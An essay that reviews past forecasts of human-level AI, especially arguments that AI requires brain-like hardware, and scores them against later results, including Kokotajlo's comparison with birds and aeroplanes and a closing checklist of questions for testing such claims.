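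The enthusiasts' timelines may turn out to have been the closest. AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey* covers 60 people at a 2011 conference on general AI, nearly half of whom expected AGI before 2030. Many researchers at the time thought this was wishful thinking, but it is now a common forecast. The enthusiasts were worse at predicting the method. The AGI-09 respondents mostly favoured designs that combined many techniques, and nearly half of Müller and Bostrom's AGI group selected whole-brain emulation, but the field's recent progress came mainly from very large neural networks.

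Short-range forecasts are easier to score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected models to manage three-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. The forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

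The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

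Todd gives two reasons for his errors, neither related to hardware. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he was unsure whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady, a score can take as long to go from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20, so a small early gain can signal a large one later. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

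A survey respondent in Oxford in 2011 expected human-level AI within five years of "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians". Todd thinks AI has arguably already passed human level at solving mathematical problems. If he is right, the respondent's forecast implies human-level AI by 2031 at the latest.

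## Why arguments from the brain gave poor forecasts

Todd traced his errors to misreading trends in AI. People who argued from the brain usually made their mistake at an earlier step in their reasoning, when they decided what the brain's workings implied about machines. The table lists the main cases.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Ability ruled out or date named | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
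| Penrose: understanding needs non-computable physics | Necessity | Original mathematical insight | Digital machines have shown it; his strict claim about all mathematical truth is beyond this test |
| Various writers: AI must wait for quantum computers | Necessity | General intelligence on ordinary chips | No major advance in AI has needed a quantum computer |
| Fifth Generation: parallel logic machines lead to AI | Route | Near-human intelligence in the 1990s | Met its speed target, but not this one |
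| Hillis: thinking needs massive parallelism | Necessity, in practice | Summing up a painting on a conventional computer | Largely right about training, less so about running small models |
| Mead: analog chips save energy | Efficiency | Digital chips stuck near 10⁻⁹ joules per operation | Digital chips went far lower; the analog saving is still open |
| Versace and Chandler: AI needs memristors | Necessity, then efficiency | Cheap brain-like systems by 2015 | Missed |
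| Markram: a computer can simulate a human brain | Timeline | 2019, then 2023 | Missed both |
| Hanson: emulation comes before designed AI | Route | Designed AI in two to four centuries | Looks badly wrong |
| Searle: no program is enough for understanding | Necessity, for understanding only | None | No machine's performance can refute it |
| Kelly: human-like thought needs wet tissue | Necessity | No general-purpose AI (a separate argument) | Failed |
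| Landgrebe and Smith: no computer can match the mind | Necessity | Conversation that passes for human | Failed for typed conversation |
| Hinton, before 2023: brain-like machines will do better | Route | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | He dropped both views |
| Moravec: AI comes when computers match the brain | Timeline | Machines surpass people by 2038 | Good on hardware; the AI date is still open |
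| Cotra: AI comes when training runs reach a biological anchor | Timeline | Median of 2052 | Probably about twenty years too late |

Most of the claims that ruled out an ability or named an early date have failed. Searle's claim has survived because it did neither. Hillis was the closest to right among those who said ordinary computers were inadequate, and he based his argument on the speed of signals and the amount of idle silicon as well as on the brain.

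### From how brains work to how machines must work

The human brain shows that one mechanism can produce conversation, but not how many others could. The conclusion that a machine needs the brain's mechanism depends on the further premise that no other would work, and few of these writers defended that premise. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, simply assumed that general AI would have to emulate the system that produces human intelligence.

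The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar leap in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found much of Dreyfus's paper remarkably prescient. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that good chess computers were still far off. He saw that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognize objects and understand ambiguous sentences, and that the programs of 1965 had nothing comparable. He concluded that nobody could yet do anything that led directly to intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think of "non-digital automata".

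Dreyfus was right about what was missing from programs that followed hand-written rules, but he wrongly concluded that digital hardware could not supply it. Computers of the same basic kind as those he wrote about later learned to handle ambiguous language from examples.

### Choosing the feature that matters

Even if AI had to copy something from the brain, researchers would still have to decide what to copy. Hameroff chose microtubules, Mead chose analog currents, the SyNAPSE engineers chose spikes, and Markram chose the flow of ions through individual cells. They tended to pick the part they knew best. The 2008 roadmap for brain emulation shows how much this choice matters, since the levels of detail its workshop participants found plausible differed ten-millionfold in the computing they required.

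The brain has given engineers good ideas to try, but it has been a much less reliable guide to what they can leave out. The clearest way to test whether a task requires a feature is to build a system that does the task without it. Language models have no microtubules or ion channels, and almost none use spikes, so conversation and mathematical proof don't require any of these. The models do have huge numbers of weighted connections that change as they learn, an idea that came from the brain.

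### From what is possible to when it will happen

A correct view of what AI requires isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. Yudkowsky's three factors imply that a forecaster also has to know how fast people's knowledge is growing and how much computing they will need at each stage. Markram believed that a computer could simulate a brain and predicted that one would in ten years, but he had no practical way to get the brain's wiring diagram. Schulman made the opposite inference, becoming more confident after decades of failure that nobody could describe the mind as a procedure.

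Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from enough work and money, such as faster chips, and managers can often predict it quite well. Insight depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and they thought it was very hard to predict when someone would solve it. In 2026 AI systems solved several other famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, so enough computing can now produce some insights too. The distinction is therefore less sharp than it was in 2014, which is a reason to expect faster progress than the old pace of discovery would suggest.

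One way to test a forecasting model is to imagine that history had gone differently. If video games had never become popular, cheap graphics chips would have arrived later, and AlexNet very probably would have too, but the human brain would have been the same. Facts about the brain alone therefore can't determine when AI arrives.

### Birds and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), criticised arguments that AI must be far away because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. He imagined someone in the late 1800s making the same case against flying machines. This person could point out that birds flap, while the machines have propellers and fixed wings, and that birds grow new feathers and recover from damage. They could add that a diagram of bones and muscles might be too coarse to explain flight, which could depend on how air seeps between the feathers.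 These points were true or at least reasonable, but they didn't stop people from building aeroplanes.

A friend who read his draft had raised nearly the same objections to neural networks, arguing that brains probably don't learn by backpropagation, that a wiring diagram might leave out essential chemistry, and that brains can grow new cells and reassign old ones after an injury.

Kokotajlo argues that evolution makes things complicated and efficient even when a simple, wasteful design would do the job. Suppose a very simple network could match a human mind if it were ten times the size of a brain and trained for ten times as long. Evolution could hardly have produced that design. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would not fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators many more chances to kill the child. Instincts and specialized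 circuits were a better solution, and evolution could find them through variation among millions of animals over millions of generations. Some of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want food, safety and children rather than contribute to intelligence.

The brain would therefore look complicated whether AI was easy or hard to build. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how little this evidence should count. Let H be the claim that human-level AI is very hard to build, and E the observation that the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Then:

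odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that AI is very hard. She thinks E had a 99 per cent chance of being true if AI is very hard, and a 90 per cent chance if it is not. The ratio of these chances is 1.1, so her odds become 1.1 to 1, and her belief that AI is very hard rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, she would need evidence that is nine times as likely if AI is very hard as if it is not.

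People who argue from the brain often list many of its features. If ten features each had a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which would raise a belief of 50 per cent to 72 per cent. But the features are not independent, because evolution produced them all. Someone who already knows that evolution produces intricate organs should not be much surprised by the tenth intricate detail.

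The figure of 1.1 is only an illustration, but it fits Kokotajlo's view that such facts are "almost zero evidence". Someone who thinks the figure should be much higher has to explain why the brain would have been simpler if a simple design could work.

### What a better argument would look like

Kokotajlo thought an argument from the brain could succeed, but it would have to show that AI needs a certain property and that engineers won't find a way to provide it soon after they have big enough networks and enough training. He thought the best candidate for this property was data efficiency, the ability to learn a lot from few examples.

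He sketched the argument himself. A slow learner can do work with plenty of data, such as answering calls or driving trucks. But it could not run a company or design new chips, because it would make too many expensive mistakes while learning, and the world would have changed by the time it had learned enough. Larger networks do learn from fewer examples, but on this argument they improve too slowly to catch up with people. Researchers have also tried for decades to make small networks learn efficiently, so there is little reason to expect sudden success with big ones.

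Kokotajlo wasn't convinced, because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it looked.

The results since then are mixed. Language models still train on thousands of times more text than a person ever meets, yet they have found new algorithms and proved famous conjectures, so those abilities did not require human data efficiency. Data efficiency also improved quickly in one narrow field, Atari games. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero matched or beat human testers on about half of 26 games after roughly two hours of play on each. But running a company for years or working in an unfamiliar kitchen offers far fewer examples than mathematics or Atari, so the argument could still be right about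 that kind of work.

### Objections to the comparison with flight

Flight may be an unusually favourable example. Nuclear fusion has a natural model in the sun, and physicists have known for decades roughly what temperature, density and confinement a reactor needs, but no fusion power station sells electricity. This counts against the idea that engineers need only a few more years once they know the key quantities, though it doesn't affect the point about needless complexity, because evolution did not design the sun. Kokotajlo called his own evidence weak and wanted someone to study many more inventions with a counterpart in nature.

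Another objection is that insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved flight separately, whereas human-level intelligence has appeared only once, which suggests that intelligence is harder. Parts of intelligence may have evolved several times. Dolphins, for instance, can learn a new game from a trainer in minutes. But different species may have inherited such abilities from a common ancestor. The rarity of human-level intelligence is better evidence of difficulty than the brain's complexity is, because a trait that evolves easily is more likely to evolve repeatedly. However, it is evidence about what is hard for evolution, and engineers have options that evolution doesn't, such as building a computer the size of a warehouse.

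Kokotajlo also used flight to support a positive claim. He guessed that the key quantity was engines' power-to-weight ratio, and an assistant then collected figures for historical engines. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo inferred that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, while insight and experiment determined who invented it. He made his guess before he saw the data, but he already knew when the Wright brothers flew, so the finding is much weaker evidence than it would be if someone had published it in 1890.

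He also argued that more power makes the design problem easier, since a crude machine can fly if its engine is strong enough. His example was a craft with rotors on top and its weight low down. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity would not keep it stable, so extra power would not have solved the problem of controlling it.

The corresponding milestone for AI is a network as large as a human brain that has trained for as long as a human lifetime. An optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects human-level AI within a few years of that point. Measured by total computation, GPT-4 passed Cotra's version of this milestone, and AI gained many human abilities over the next few years. But by Hinton's count, GPT-4's generation of chatbots had only a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" loosely defined, so nobody can score the forecast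 exactly.

### How to test different kinds of prediction

Armstrong and colleagues sort statements about future AI into four types. They count any statement that events could prove false as a prediction, even an undated one. The tests in the table are based on their advice, with examples from the cases above where possible.

| Type | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | A simulated human brain by 2019 | Check the date; until then, check the forecaster's earlier predictions |
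| Scenario | If human-level AI is cheap to copy, mass unemployment follows | Look for unstated assumptions; check the outcome if the condition is met |
| Plan | Build AI by scanning and simulating a brain | Test each step separately |
| General statement about AI | No program is enough for understanding | Work out what it implies about machines, and test that |

Philosophical arguments mostly belong to the last type, and deriving a prediction from them takes some work. Armstrong and colleagues drew one from Searle's argument by imagining two teams trying to pass the Turing test, one with ordinary computers and the other with brain-like components. If only the brain-like machine can understand, and faking understanding is harder than having it, the second team should be more likely to succeed. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge. GPT-4.5 has since passed a five-minute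 version of the test on conventional hardware, and no machine with brain-like components has come close. Searle could fairly reject the prediction, since he assumed from the start that a program might converse perfectly. A defender could add that the two approaches never had equal budgets.

John Lucas's version of the argument from Gödel's theorem has a hidden premise. It treats a computer program as an ideal reasoner that immediately knows everything its axioms imply. Neither real programs nor people reason this way. The argument also suggests a weaker prediction, that advanced AIs would have trouble with statements about themselves. There is little sign of this in language models, which discuss Gödel's theorem as readily as other subjects.

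A dated forecast is easier to score, but its author's credentials may not help anyone judge it in advance. Leading experts wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one problem, such as using language or forming concepts. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a reasonable person at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth group, who turned out to be much further from the truth than Dreyfus.

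Armstrong and colleagues had more confidence in explicit models than in personal judgement. Nine volunteers checked 172 statements about 2009 from a 1999 book by Ray Kurzweil, who had based his forecasts mainly on exponential trends in computing. In 42 per cent of their assessments, they rated the statement true or weakly true, which is a good result for such specific claims. Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 in reviews he had commissioned himself. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advised readers to pay more attention to his trends than to his judgement.

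Their paper also repeats the 2012 finding about experts' dates that came from a spreadsheet error.

### The same reasoning produced dates that were too early

Optimists also argued from biology. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then just cost many times more. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost around $500 million. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who collected many early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

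People who think AI must be far off often point out that evolution needed billions of years to make a brain. I. J. Good used the same history to argue that the last step was short. Both arguments treat the time evolution took as a measure of how hard the work will be for engineers, although evolution and engineers search for designs in very different ways.

Moravec's hopes for the 1980s and Markram's ten-year forecast were also much too early. Over a third of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and colleagues analysed put AI 15 to 25 years away. A rough sense that AI was a couple of decades away probably explains many of these dates better than any theory of the brain does.

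Forecasts have erred in both directions, so a flaw in one is not a reason to expect AI later. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander criticizes people who found faults in Cotra's model and concluded that they had nothing to worry about, even though her largest error had made her predicted date too late.

### Which predictions people remember

Failed predictions are easy to collect because people enjoy quoting them, but some of the quotations are misleading. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three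 to eight years. Minsky angrily denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon for months, although Shakey could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Collections of forecasts also draw on a narrower range of people than they appear to. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one widely used set came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. In the 1972 poll, by contrast, about seven in ten computer scientists expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years.

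Vague predictions can't be scored. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to measure the accuracy of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. He learned little, because many were too imprecise to judge and the forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were. The claim that machines will never "really" think is harder to prove wrong than the claim that they will never hold a conversation, but it is also less informative.

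The record of necessity claims is also biased, because events can disprove a claim that digital computers will never do something but can't confirm it. Any list of settled necessity claims will therefore consist entirely of failures, even if many of the unsettled ones are correct. A fairer test would list every ability that sceptics had ruled out by a certain year and count how many machines have gained since. Conversation would count as gained, and looking after children in a playground would not. Without such a count, the long run of failures is good evidence against the particular claims that failed, but it can't show how often claims of this kind fail.

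### When an argument from mechanism works

Some arguments about what a machine can never do are strong. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Hillis similarly argued that the speed of signals limits how fast a computer that does one thing at a time can become. Designers got round part of this limit by making processors much smaller than he had assumed, but clock speeds still levelled off at a few billion ticks a second, and much of the later growth in computing came from parallel processors.

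Flight offers an example with a formula. An aircraft that flies level at a steady speed needs engine power of

P = W × v / (R × η)

where W is its weight, v its speed, R the ratio of lift to drag, and η the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful work. With a weight of 3,300 newtons, a speed of 13 metres per second, a ratio of 8 and a propeller efficiency of 0.75, roughly the Wright brothers' figures, the answer is about 7,000 watts. Their engine supplied about 9,000. An engineer with a weaker engine could have used the formula to prove that the machine would not fly, and also to work out how much more power it needed.

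These arguments rely on a well-tested law, express the limit and the requirement in the same units, and cover every design in question. Mead based his forecast for digital chips on the circuits of his time, so it did not cover later designs, which saved energy by using simpler arithmetic and moving data shorter distances.

Forecasts about AI usually go wrong in estimating how much computing human-level thought needs, because nobody knows the minimum. For example, *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* quotes an earlier argument by Tim Dettmers that computers would reach hard physical limits within a couple of years, fall far short of the brain's processing power, and leave AI models with little room to improve, but models went on improving. The speed of light and the need to remove heat limit what a chip can do, but a company can buy more chips, and an AI needs to match the brain's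 processing power only if it works as the brain does.

Working systems now give firmer evidence than the brain does about how much computing a task requires. If a model running on ordinary chips can do a task with a known amount of computing, the task can't require more than that, however the brain does it.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

When someone next says that AI needs a special kind of hardware, a reader can ask:

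1. **What will ordinary chips be unable to do?** A claim that names no ability or date is not a forecast, however interesting its philosophy.
2. **Is the hardware necessary, or only quicker or cheaper?** A chip that saves energy is no evidence that other chips can't do the work.
3. **Does anything already have the ability without the special feature?** One working example is enough to show that the feature isn't necessary.
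4. **Why this feature of the brain?** Its supporters should be able to explain why it matters more than the spikes, microtubules or ion channels that others have chosen.
5. **Could a digital computer simulate it, and at what cost?** If it could, the claim depends on a number, and someone should supply both the number and the amount of computing available.
6. **What would stop engineers from finding a substitute?** A property can be essential and still take only a few years to provide.
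7. **Would the same argument have ruled out something that computers now do?** If it would have ruled out conversation or original proofs, it contains a mistake, even if nobody has found the faulty step.
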